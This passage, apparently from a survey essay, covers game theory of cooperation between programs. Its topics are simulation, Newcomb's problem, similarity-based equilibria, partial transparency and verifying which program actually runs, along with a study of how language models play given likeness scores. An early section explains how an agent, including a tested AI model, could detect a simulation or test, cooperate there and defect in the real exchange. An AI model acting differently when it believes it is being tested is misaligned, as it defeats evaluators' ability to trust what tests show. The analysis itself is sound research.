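Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. It therefore also supports unfair outcomes. One agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect permanently if the partner objects.

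A FairBot cooperates because its owner had a reason to submit it, whereas the agents in this model decide for themselves when the time comes, and each still has a reason to cooperate. This partly solves the compliance problem. Bill was tempted to stay at home because Rose had already helped him and could no longer respond. An agent that doesn't know whether it is real or simulated can't be sure that its choice comes too late to matter.

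### What if an agent can tell that it is being simulated?

This reason to cooperate disappears if the agent can tell whether it is in a simulation. With the single simulation, everyone knows which pair is real, and the real agents defect. Kovarik and colleagues claim only that if the simulation is good enough, an agent will be unable to tell, and they grant that this can be a problem. Alice's tests depend on a similar assumption, that Bobble's assistant either doesn't learn that she is testing it or can't react if it does.

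In a program game, the rules can guarantee that the opponent cannot tell whether it is being simulated. FairBot gives the simulated opponent the same input that the opponent receives in the real game. In the version with random lists, a list with its first three numbers missing looks like any other list, so it doesn't reveal the simulation either.

But suppose Bill's program could read a clock, or count how many other programs were running. It could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the real exchange. Rose's FairBot would see it cooperate and hand over her cap, and Bill would get 3. The detector doesn't have to be very good. If it never mistakes the real exchange for a simulation and recognizes a simulation with probability *d*, Bill's average is 1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*d*]. He does better than the 2 he gets from cooperating whenever *d* is at least one half. If the detector also made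 him cooperate by mistake in half of all real exchanges, it would have to recognize about three quarters of simulations to beat cooperating when ε is small.

Weaker clues are enough in some games. When programs draw their own random numbers, a simulated program always has fewer steps to look at than the program running it. A program that finds many steps ahead of it therefore has some evidence that it is real. Cooper and colleagues use this in their proof about the pirates, where a pirate defects only when his program has drawn a large enough number of steps. This doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs and a small ε, because Rose's program detects such defections almost as often as they happen, and Bill loses 2 from her response for every 1 he gains.

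Bill's program could also try to block a simulation by never finishing. Oesterheld's note allows for a rule that counts a program that never finishes as defecting. Under that rule, stalling gets Bill the same result as defecting, because his program also stalls in the real game.

Rose the farmer has no copy of Bill to run, so the closest she can come to simulating him is to test him, perhaps by lending him a tool in the spring to see whether he returns it. If he suspects that she is testing him before she commits to a day's work in his fields, he can return the tool and still stay home when her crops are ripe. She learns more from the test if he can't distinguish it from the occasions that matter. But he leaves for Florida after the harvest, so he will know which occasion is the last.

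## Does likeness between two agents link their choices?

Bill may have a reason to expect Rose's cooperation without any test or signal. Suppose they are *replicas*, meaning that each reasons exactly as the other does, and both know this. They choose at the same time in separate rooms. Since they are bound to do the same thing, each will get 2 if they hand over their caps and 1 if they keep them, so it seems obvious that Bill should hand his over. But his choice can't affect Rose's, and whatever she does, he is better off by 1 if he keeps his cap.

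### Superrational thinkers

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent twenty friends a letter posing a version of this problem, which he reprints in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice would count as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. The friends could not consult one another, and each was to try only to get as much money as possible.

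Hofstadter thought they should all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two students who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players choose C or all choose D. Each does better if all choose C, and a player who sees this chooses C. Hofstadter called such players *superrational*.

His friends mostly disagreed. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were for defection, and one of the other two came from a coin toss. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the problem, wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it because his choice would not affect anyone else's.

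The comparison with arithmetic supports only part of Hofstadter's argument. It suggests that correct reasoners will agree, but the schoolchildren write 39 because it is the right answer, not because they would all benefit from writing it. If correct reasoning leads to D, all correct reasoners will choose D, however much they would have gained by all choosing C. Hofstadter needs a further premise about how a player should use the knowledge that others will choose as he does, and decision theorists disagree about this.

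### How alike is alike enough?

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by how good an outcome one can expect, given that one does it. Bill's choice is evidence about Rose's, so on this view he should consider what each option would indicate about hers. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and Bill's choice causes nothing in Rose's room.

Let *s* be the chance that Rose does the same as Bill, whichever act he chooses. If he cooperates, he gets 2 with chance *s* and otherwise nothing, so cooperating is worth 2*s*. If he defects, he gets 1 with chance *s* and 3 otherwise, so defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*. Evidential theory therefore recommends cooperating when 2*s* > 3 − 2*s*, that is, when *s* is above ¾.

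| Chance that Rose does the same (*s*) | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

This is the old condition that *p* − *q* must exceed ½, where Rose cooperates with probability *p* if Bill cooperates and *q* if he defects. Here *p* is *s* and *q* is 1 − *s*.

A causal theorist assigns the same probability to Rose's cooperation whether Bill cooperates or defects, since Bill cannot change it. Defecting then has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating, as in the original dominance argument, even if *s* is exactly 1.

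Most people are not replicas, and Hofstadter asked how much one person's choice reveals about the choices of others. Suppose Bill has no idea what share of people cooperate, so every share from none to all seems equally likely to him. If he treats his own choice as a sample of one, his estimate of the share rises from a half to two thirds when he cooperates and falls to one third when he defects. That makes *s* two thirds, which is below the threshold for cooperating. It is also below the threshold of 5/7, or about 0.71, set by Hofstadter's payoffs, so even an evidential theorist could have defected in his game. Bill's choice would be strong enough evidence only if he already believed that people lean heavily one way, without knowing which way.

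### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The dispute between these theories usually centres on *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take only the opaque box usually get the million. But the contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

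Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces this same choice. Bill's own cap corresponds to the thousand, which he can keep or give up. Rose's cap corresponds to the million, and nothing Bill does now affects whether he gets it too.

The last step is to show that Rose can play the part of the predictor. Lewis points out that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process from which one *could* predict the choice. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of Bill faces a replica of his situation. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position. Rose is probably a poor replica of Bill, but Newcomb's problem doesn't need a very good one.

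Lewis calculates how reliable the prediction must be for the two theories to disagree. If *r* is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger, the average reliability, as the agent estimates it, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2. With prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, this threshold is only 0.5005. Bill's own cap is worth 1 to him and Rose's is worth 2, so *r* is ½ and the threshold is again ¾.

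Lewis would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He grants that people who cooperate with others like themselves can justifiably expect cooperation in return. But whether Bill receives Rose's cap doesn't depend on what he does with his own, so he would be giving up a cap for nothing.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in the right way in his own half. He calls this *quasi-causing* and says it guarantees results as well as real causation does.

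Lewis and Leslie can agree on all the facts of such a case but differ over whether Bill should hold Rose's act fixed while he compares his own two acts. If he does, he finds that defecting gains him an extra 1. Leslie would say that Bill can never get this gain, because a true double cannot hand over her cap while he keeps his. That argument is persuasive for perfect doubles but less so at an *s* of 0.8, where Bill's act doesn't guarantee Rose's and he might end up with both caps.

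### Are they really the same problem?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ significantly. Bermúdez objects that Lewis must assume that the players are confident they are alike. Such players can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. A Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes, so a player who regards two of them as practically impossible does not believe he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

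*There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against this objection. Based on the figures, the objection also seems to apply only to extreme cases. When *s* is 0.8, the two theories already disagree about what Bill should do, even though he still thinks there is a one in five chance that he and Rose will act differently.

Bermúdez has also argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strategic choice and Newcomb's problem a parametric one, in Gauthier's sense, because Rose has a stake in the outcome and the predictor doesn't. But Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, describes versions in which the predictor has preferences too, and in which both parties would rather see one box taken and predicted than two.

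Sobel also maintains that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. Suppose Bill is 98% sure that he will cooperate and, for unrelated reasons, 98% sure that Rose will. He can be 96% sure that they will act alike. But if he defected, he would still expect her to cooperate, because his reasons for expecting it have nothing to do with him. Then *p* and *q* are equal, and both theories tell him to defect. A record of two agents making the same choices may therefore show much less than it seems to. Bill needs to know whether Rose would probably defect in the cases where he does.

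### Is likeness a kind of assurance?

If Rose matches Bill nine times in ten, he has good reason to expect her to cooperate if he does. An evidential theorist counts this as assurance, and the matching also gives the low *q* that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. A causal theorist will say that the matching only helps Bill predict Rose's choice, since his defecting would not cause her to defect but would only be evidence that she was probably going to defect anyway.

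On either view, Bill can't predict what Rose will do from likeness alone. They would act alike whether they both cooperated or both defected, and the promises of two imitators allow the same two outcomes. Replicas who follow evidential theory cooperate, and replicas who follow causal theory defect. Replicas who are constrained maximizers might do either, because each acts on the expectation that the other shares their own inclination. This is the same circularity problem, with Bill's own inclination in place of a prediction about Rose.

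An evidential theorist avoids the circle by comparing what he could expect if he cooperated with what he could expect if he defected. Both expectations follow from the likeness, so he can work them out without first predicting his own choice.

But he can lose this advantage by noticing his inclinations. Suppose that Bill and Rose are alike only in their first impulses. Each is equally likely to lean either way, they lean the same way 95% of the time, and each then acts on the impulse 90% of the time, independently of the other. Before Bill looks inward, he can calculate that Rose's act will match his about 79% of the time, which is just enough for cooperation. Then he notices that he leans towards cooperating. Rose is now 86% likely to cooperate whatever he does next, since whether he follows his impulse is no evidence about whether she follows hers. Cooperating is now worth 1.72 and defecting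 2.72, so he should keep his cap even according to evidential theory. The same would be true if he had noticed the opposite impulse.

If Rose reasons the same way, she overrides her impulse too, and both defect. One agent's inclination to cooperate is therefore good evidence of the other's, but it supports cooperation only if they also act on that inclination in the same way. This holds for exact replicas, because any second thoughts Bill has will also occur to Rose, right up to the moment of acting, but it may not hold for two people with similar temperaments.

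### When agents can see how alike they are

So far Bill has been unable to change how similar he is to Rose. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players who can change their similarity. Each player submits a *policy*, which acts on the player's behalf. Each policy receives a single number that indicates how differently the two policies make this decision, but it doesn't see the other's text. The number might come from a mediator who has examined both policies. Duclaux and colleagues count this as a case of partial transparency.

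In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the difference it observes is at most its threshold, and otherwise defects. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each policy and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If Bill submits 0.5 and Rose submits 0.75, the gap is 0.25. Bill's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. Rose's cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

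If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Rose does this and Bill submits something lower. The last column uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make the other player's cooperation worth 3 instead of 2:

| Bill's threshold | Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates | Bill gets (3, 2, 1, 0) | Bill gets (4, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
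| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If Bill lowers his threshold, his policy defects more, but the gap also widens, so Rose's policy defects more too, at half the rate. With the running payoffs, he gains twice as much from her cooperation as he loses by his own, so lowering his threshold leaves him no better or worse off until it drops below 0.5. This is enough for an equilibrium, though a weak one. With the higher payoffs, any reduction leaves him worse off. Raising his threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it also widens the gap.

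A causal decision theorist can accept every line of this table. In the dilemma between replicas, Bill's defection would only have been *evidence* that Rose defects. Here, if Bill submits a less similar policy, he changes the number that Rose's policy receives, which causes it to defect. Bill's choice of policy is an ordinary strategic decision, so Lewis would have the same reason as Hofstadter to submit a 1.

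This holds only if the policies run as submitted. If a policy could deliberate again after receiving its number, it would face the dilemma between replicas again, and a causal decision theorist defects in that dilemma.

### What a measure of likeness can support

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this example, and so is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. If both players submit 0.4, for instance, each cooperates 40% of the time. Increasing the range of the noise makes no difference, since the players can raise their thresholds to match, but the shape of the noise matters. If it follows a bell curve, neither player can set a threshold above the curve's peak in equilibrium with the running payoffs, so they cooperate at most half the time.

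The main theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues is another folk theorem. In the running example, every outcome that gives both players at least 1 occurs in equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can be 0 when both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other player when the measure is 1. This amounts to the test that exact-copy programs use, and it too can support unfair terms, such as Rose always cooperating while Bill cooperates only two thirds of the time.

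Such a measure has little to do with likeness, because it assigns no difference to two policies that behave differently. A second theorem rules out these cases by requiring that the measure treat the players alike and that no policy look more similar to another than an exact copy would. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Then, in games like the running example, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Relying on likeness therefore removes the unfair outcomes that full access to each other's programs allows, but both players could still defect.

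Two agents will probably end up defecting against each other if they have to learn their policies by trial and error. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating is itself a skill to be learned. Mutual cooperation scored −1 for each player and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to score as high as possible against the other's current policy. In 26 runs from a random start, they averaged −5.26. When the opponent's choice doesn't depend on likeness, a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar policies, so neither network starts to.

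The researchers then tried training each network, before the pairs adjusted to each other, to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. In 26 of 28 runs, the pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' scores typically differed by only about 0.04. But the networks had cooperated almost fully at first, and they lost much of this cooperation as they adjusted to each other. Random opponents are also easy to tell from copies, so this training may not prepare a network for a skilled defector that closely resembles it.

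### Language models and likeness scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told each of nine large language models that its similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%, then asked it to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, and its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further.

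These models' choices cannot affect their scores, so they face the dilemma between replicas rather than the game of submitted policies. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would act as they did, and calculated as an evidential decision theorist would. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like Lewis, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence.

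Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept based on this kind of reasoning. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep the same strategy. If Bill and Rose both plan to cooperate, Bill expects 3 − 2*b* from switching to defection and 2 from continuing to cooperate. If both plan to defect, he expects 2*b* from switching to cooperation and 1 from continuing to defect. Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above ½.

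This threshold is lower than the earlier one of ¾ because *b* and *s* measure different things, but both thresholds require *p* − *q* to exceed ½. That difference equals 2*s* − 1 in the first calculation, where a Rose who fails to match Bill does the opposite. It equals *b* in the second, where she instead keeps her original choice, which may well be the same as his.

A score is useful only if it helps predict how the other agent will act, and the models were poor at judging whether it did. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized such a score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The models also overestimated their likeness to one another. When the researchers based the score on how often two models gave the same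 answers to a very hard exam, the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the likeness for themselves, they averaged 1.62, although their exam answers were no more alike than before.

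## What can be relied on when a decision procedure is only partly visible?

A likeness score gives an agent one fact about the other's program. Rose might instead know who wrote Bill's program, how it behaved in a few trials, or everything it contains except one file. If part of the text is missing, she can't check it for an exact match, and FairBot may not find the proof it needs. Duclaux and colleagues study how much cooperation remains possible when each player has an incomplete view of the other.

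In this model, a transparency map gives Rose's program a belief about which program Bill submitted from the fixed list, but not the text of that program. The belief depends on which program Bill actually submitted. Several programs may produce the same belief, in which case Rose's program has to treat them alike.

### Switches that leave no trace

Suppose two programs on the list look the same to Rose, but one will cooperate with her program and the other will defect. Her program does the same thing whichever one Bill submits, so he gets 1 more by submitting the one that defects, just as he does by defecting in the original game.

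A player has *undetectable deviations* if a switch of this kind is always available. Take any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive, and any act the player might prefer. The list must contain a program that returns this act on this belief and looks exactly like the original to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that neither player chooses at random.) The proof is short:

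1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and suppose that Bill would get more from a different act if Rose's act stayed the same.
2. The list contains a program that returns this better act on the belief Bill's program receives, and that Rose cannot distinguish from the one he submitted.
3. If he submits it, Rose's program receives the same belief as before and returns the same act.
4. Bill therefore gains by switching, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all. In a real equilibrium, each player's act must already be the best reply to the other's.
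5. Conversely, take any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. The players can submit programs that always perform those acts. Neither program reacts to anything, so neither player gains by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome if even one player can deviate undetectably. Suppose Bill can. He then defects in every pure equilibrium, because defecting is his best reply whether Rose cooperates or defects. Rose would get 0 by cooperating, and a program that always defects guarantees her at least 1, so she defects too.

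The proof doesn't extend to players who choose their programs at random. Bill's program might then receive any of several beliefs, so he would need one substitute that defects whichever one it receives. The definition guarantees a substitute for each belief, but these substitutes may differ.

Rose can know a lot about Bill's program and still be unable to rely on it. Suppose the list has eight equally likely programs in four pairs, and the two programs in each pair return opposite acts on every input. Identifying Bill's program takes three bits of information. Learning which pair it belongs to gives Rose two of them, but Bill can still switch to the other program in the pair, so both players defect.

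Now suppose that Rose learns only whether Bill submitted one particular program, and he learns the same about her. This gives each of them about half a bit of information on average. Let that program cooperate if it learns that its opponent is the same program, and defect otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and if one switches to any other program, the other player's program defects. This half a bit is therefore enough to support full cooperation, even though two bits about the wrong features support none.

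Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to a principle Bengt Holmström proved about contracts: an extra signal can improve a contract if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the outcome already reveals. For example, if Rose has seen only how Bill's program responds to certain test inputs, he can replace it with one that gives the same responses and behaves differently on every other input. As with simulations, her tests are reliable only if the program can't distinguish them from the real exchange.

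### How much visibility did cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with partial transparency, using the same eight programs and the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 as in their calculations with full transparency. A program that receives a belief considers every program the belief allows and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed *caution level*, which is the same for all eight programs.

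The beliefs gave more probability to programs that more closely resembled the opponent's actual program. One family of maps measured resemblance by behaviour, counting the opponents on the list against which two programs act differently. Another measured it by code, counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. The *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief would remove on average. It is 0 when every program produces the same belief and 1 when the belief identifies the program with certainty.

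The table shows the belief that FairBot produces under the behavioural measure when the transparency level is about 0.35. The last column shows whether another FairBot would cooperate with each program if it were certain of facing it:

| Program | What it does | Probability | Would FairBot cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates | 50% | Yes |
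| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do to an unconditional cooperator | 12.5% | Yes |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects | 12.5% | No |
| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both unconditional programs | 12.5% | No |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | 6.3% | No |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with a defector, and otherwise looks for cooperation with a cooperator or an imitator | 3.1% | No |
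| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | 1.6% | Yes |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do to a defector | 1.6% | No |

When FairBot faces another FairBot, its belief about the opponent gives a combined probability of 64% to the programs FairBot would cooperate with. Two FairBots therefore cooperate at a caution level of 0.6 and defect at 0.7. When FairBot faces an unconditional defector, that probability is only 9%, so FairBot defects at either level.

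Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria at 101 transparency levels. They also simulated populations, as they had for full transparency. For each caution level, they found the lowest transparency level at which an equilibrium with certain mutual cooperation exists:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, by behaviour | Transparency needed, by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
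| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly at each threshold. With behavioural beliefs and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 and all higher levels, there is a fully cooperative equilibrium and every simulated population reaches one, even though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural beliefs, where they keep cycling among four programs and mutual cooperation occurs about 20% of the time.

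(These results assume that the proofs whose length is in doubt don't fit within the search limit. If they do fit, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also come and go at low transparency.)

The thresholds reflect the programs' caution as much as what they can see. With no transparency, FairBot accepts three of the eight programs, a total of 37.5%. This is below every caution level in the table, so FairBot defects against everyone, including its own copy. Two FairBots fail to cooperate because of this shortfall, not because a defector could pass for a FairBot.

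The beliefs reveal more than the transparency level suggests. At any level above 0, the most probable program is the one the opponent submitted, because a program resembles itself more than it resembles any other. A program that treated the most probable candidate as its opponent would be right every time, even at a level of 0.01. None of the eight programs does this, so players who could write their own, or choose their own caution level, might cooperate at much lower transparency levels than the table shows.

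Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps. It can expose a switch that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also changes every program's input, which may change what the program does.

### Players whose change of mind may show

In this model, a given program always produces the same belief, but with people, whether a change of plan shows is partly a matter of luck. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who believe that others may notice if they switch from their intended action. Gauthier also calls agents translucent, but he means that others can read their dispositions.

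Halpern and Pass give an example in which two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and news of the discussion may leak. If a firm believes the other would sue in return on hearing of its plan, it does better not to sue whenever the chance of a leak times the penalty exceeds the reward. They remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

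With the payoffs in the running example, Bill gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if Rose defects in response, so he does better by cooperating only if the chance of a leak is above one half. The leak also has to reach Rose while she can still respond, so it makes no difference in the farmers' case if Bill changes his mind after Rose has helped him.

Halpern and Pass count an act as rational if the player believes that switching to another act would not leave him better off, given how the others would react to the switch. The players don't have to specify in advance how they would respond to one another, so the theory doesn't need the levels in Nigel Howard's metagames. The players also don't need to know one another's programs.

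If players may believe anything about how others would react, this standard rules out very little. An act is irrational only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other act. (In more complicated games, one has to repeat this test, because excluding one act may cause others to fail.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so cooperation passes, and so does defection. If the players believe that nobody would react to a switch, only defection is rational, as usual. So the theory doesn't predict cooperation without further assumptions about what the players believe.

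Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, add two numbers. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. Bill intends to cooperate, and he thinks that Rose will cooperate with probability β. He also thinks that if he changed his mind, she would notice with probability α and then defect. Cooperating is worth β*b* − *c* to him on average, and defecting is worth (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good exactly when

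αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

In the running example, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so αβ must be at least ½. If Bill thinks Rose is 70% likely to cooperate, he must also think she would notice a change of mind at least 71% of the time. If he thinks she is less than 50% likely to cooperate, even certain detection would not be enough.

If people vary widely in these two beliefs, the condition fits several experimental findings. People cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the benefit is large relative to the cost. They also contribute more to a common fund when the group is larger. In the model, this is because more people might notice a change of mind and stop contributing themselves. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't. The condition fits this result because the other player can no longer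 react once their choice is known.

Other theories fit these findings too. Capraro and Halpern list regularities in how cooperation varies with the payoffs and the number of players, and they acknowledge that a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts all of them. In that model, people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off. Evidential decision theory could explain Shafir and Tversky's result, at least for players who think they are alike, because once Bill knows Rose's choice, his own is no longer evidence about it.

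Capraro and Halpern also made predictions that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested by 2014. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical luggage that an airline has damaged. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the traveller who made it also gets a bonus at the other's expense. Capraro and Halpern predicted that people would cooperate more, by claiming the maximum, when the range of permitted claims is wider. They also predicted that firms competing by naming prices between a floor and a ceiling would cooperate more, by naming the highest price, when the ceiling rises relative to the floor.

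A more direct test would be to ask people how visible they think their changes of mind are. Subjects in these experiments usually play anonymously through computers, so other players can't see them change their minds. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can often detect their plans, and cite evidence that people behave more generously when they see a picture of watching eyes. In the journal version of their article (2019), they extend the model to people who worry that their social group, or God, may be watching.

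If this explanation is right, some people cooperate because they overestimate how easily others can tell that they plan to defect. The experiments on small talk suggest that strangers can hardly detect a defector face to face, let alone through a computer. But Bill has a reason to cooperate if he *believes* that his face will give him away, whether or not it would, so Rose can still rely on him for as long as he believes this.

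### Is this the program that will act?

A transparency map starts from the program that a player submits. In practice, Bill shows Rose a text, and something has to connect this text to whatever acts for him. Otherwise he can display FairBot and run a defector. If he can display the same text whatever he runs, all his deviations are undetectable, and by the theorem's reasoning both players defect. FairBot's proofs don't help, because they are only about the text.

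Three things have to hold. The displayed program must be the one that runs, it must receive the right input, and its answer must become Bill's act. Several methods can secure some of this, and each requires Rose to trust something different:

| Method | What Rose learns | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Someone else reports which program ran, or carries out the result | That party's honesty and competence |
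| Hardware attestation | A chip signed a record of the program it loaded | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Cryptographic proof of execution | The program Bill committed to gives a certain answer on a certain input | The difficulty of certain calculations, and the correctness of the software |
| Conditional disclosure | The text of Bill's program, in exchange for hers | Bill's willingness to complete the exchange, and some other method that connects the text to his act |

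A third party that runs both programs and holds both caps can secure everything, but it could then skip the programs and swap the caps once both have arrived. A third party that only inspects Bill's program and certifies the text needs less power, but Rose then also has to be sure that Bill doesn't replace the program after the inspection.

In *hardware attestation*, Bill's program runs in a protected part of a computer chip. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Rose calculates the fingerprint of the text she has read and checks that the two match. The program's answer can also be signed, so she can check that it came from the same place. She doesn't have to trust Bill for this, but he has the chip, and if he can extract the key, he can sign a false record that looks exactly like a true one. He may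 also control the program's input, so the signed record should include it.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. Bill first publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from his program. He cannot feasibly find a different program that gives the same string. Later he runs the program and publishes a proof that the committed program, given Rose's text as input, returned a certain answer. Rose can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, with suitable methods, without seeing Bill's program. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than running the program, which matters if the program is large.

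*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) develops protocols of this kind for *mechanisms*, rules that turn people's reports into an outcome, such as the rules of an auction. The designer sends a commitment message, a verification procedure checks it, and the designer later runs the hidden mechanism. The protocols are designed to withstand an adversary with limited computing time.

Keeping the program hidden is harder when two conditional cooperators meet. FairBot works out what its opponent will do from the opponent's text, before either program has answered. If the texts are secret, each program might wait for a proof of the other's answer. But neither Bill nor Rose can prove their own program's answer until it has answered, so both programs wait forever. At least one player has to reveal enough for the other's program to reason about.

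Each player may be willing to reveal a program only if the other does the same, perhaps because the program contains private information. If both make this conditional promise, they can both keep it without revealing anything. Even if they begin an exchange, whoever goes second can read the other's program and then refuse to reveal their own. Publishing commitments to their programs beforehand would stop Bill from rewriting his after reading Rose's, but it wouldn't make him reveal it.

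If Rose's program defects against any opponent it can't read, Bill gains nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself by refusing to show his own. He gets at most 1, when he could have had 2. Rose loses nothing in the exchange of caps either, but Bill now knows whatever her program contained. The players could avoid this by sending their program texts to a third party that releases both together. The third party would need no power over the caps, but Rose would have to trust it with her secrets.

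It may be hardest to ensure that Bill acts on his program's answer. Even a perfect proof that the program returned "cooperate" doesn't guarantee that he will cooperate. If the programs control accounts and their answers are payments, checking the program is enough, because the answer is itself the act. But with farm work, Bill could publish his program, prove that it answered "help", and still leave before Rose's corn is ripe.

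## Will agents who can commit choose commitments that fit together?

Suppose that Bill and Rose can read each other's programs in full, and that the programs will run exactly as displayed. Each must still choose a program before knowing what the other has chosen. If Bill submits FairBot, he gets 2 only if Rose submits a program that cooperates with it, and she has no program yet for him to read. He now needs assurance about which program she will choose instead of how she will act, and he can't get it by writing a better program himself. Franssen raised the same difficulty for Gauthier, pointing out that two people who are both still choosing their dispositions have nothing to base their choice on.

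### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows how wide the choice is. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can produce a pair of average payoffs if and only if the pair is feasible and individually rational. *Feasible* means the players could get these payoffs in the original game by randomizing independently. *Individually rational* means each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they play their best response. In the running example, the minimax payoff is 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

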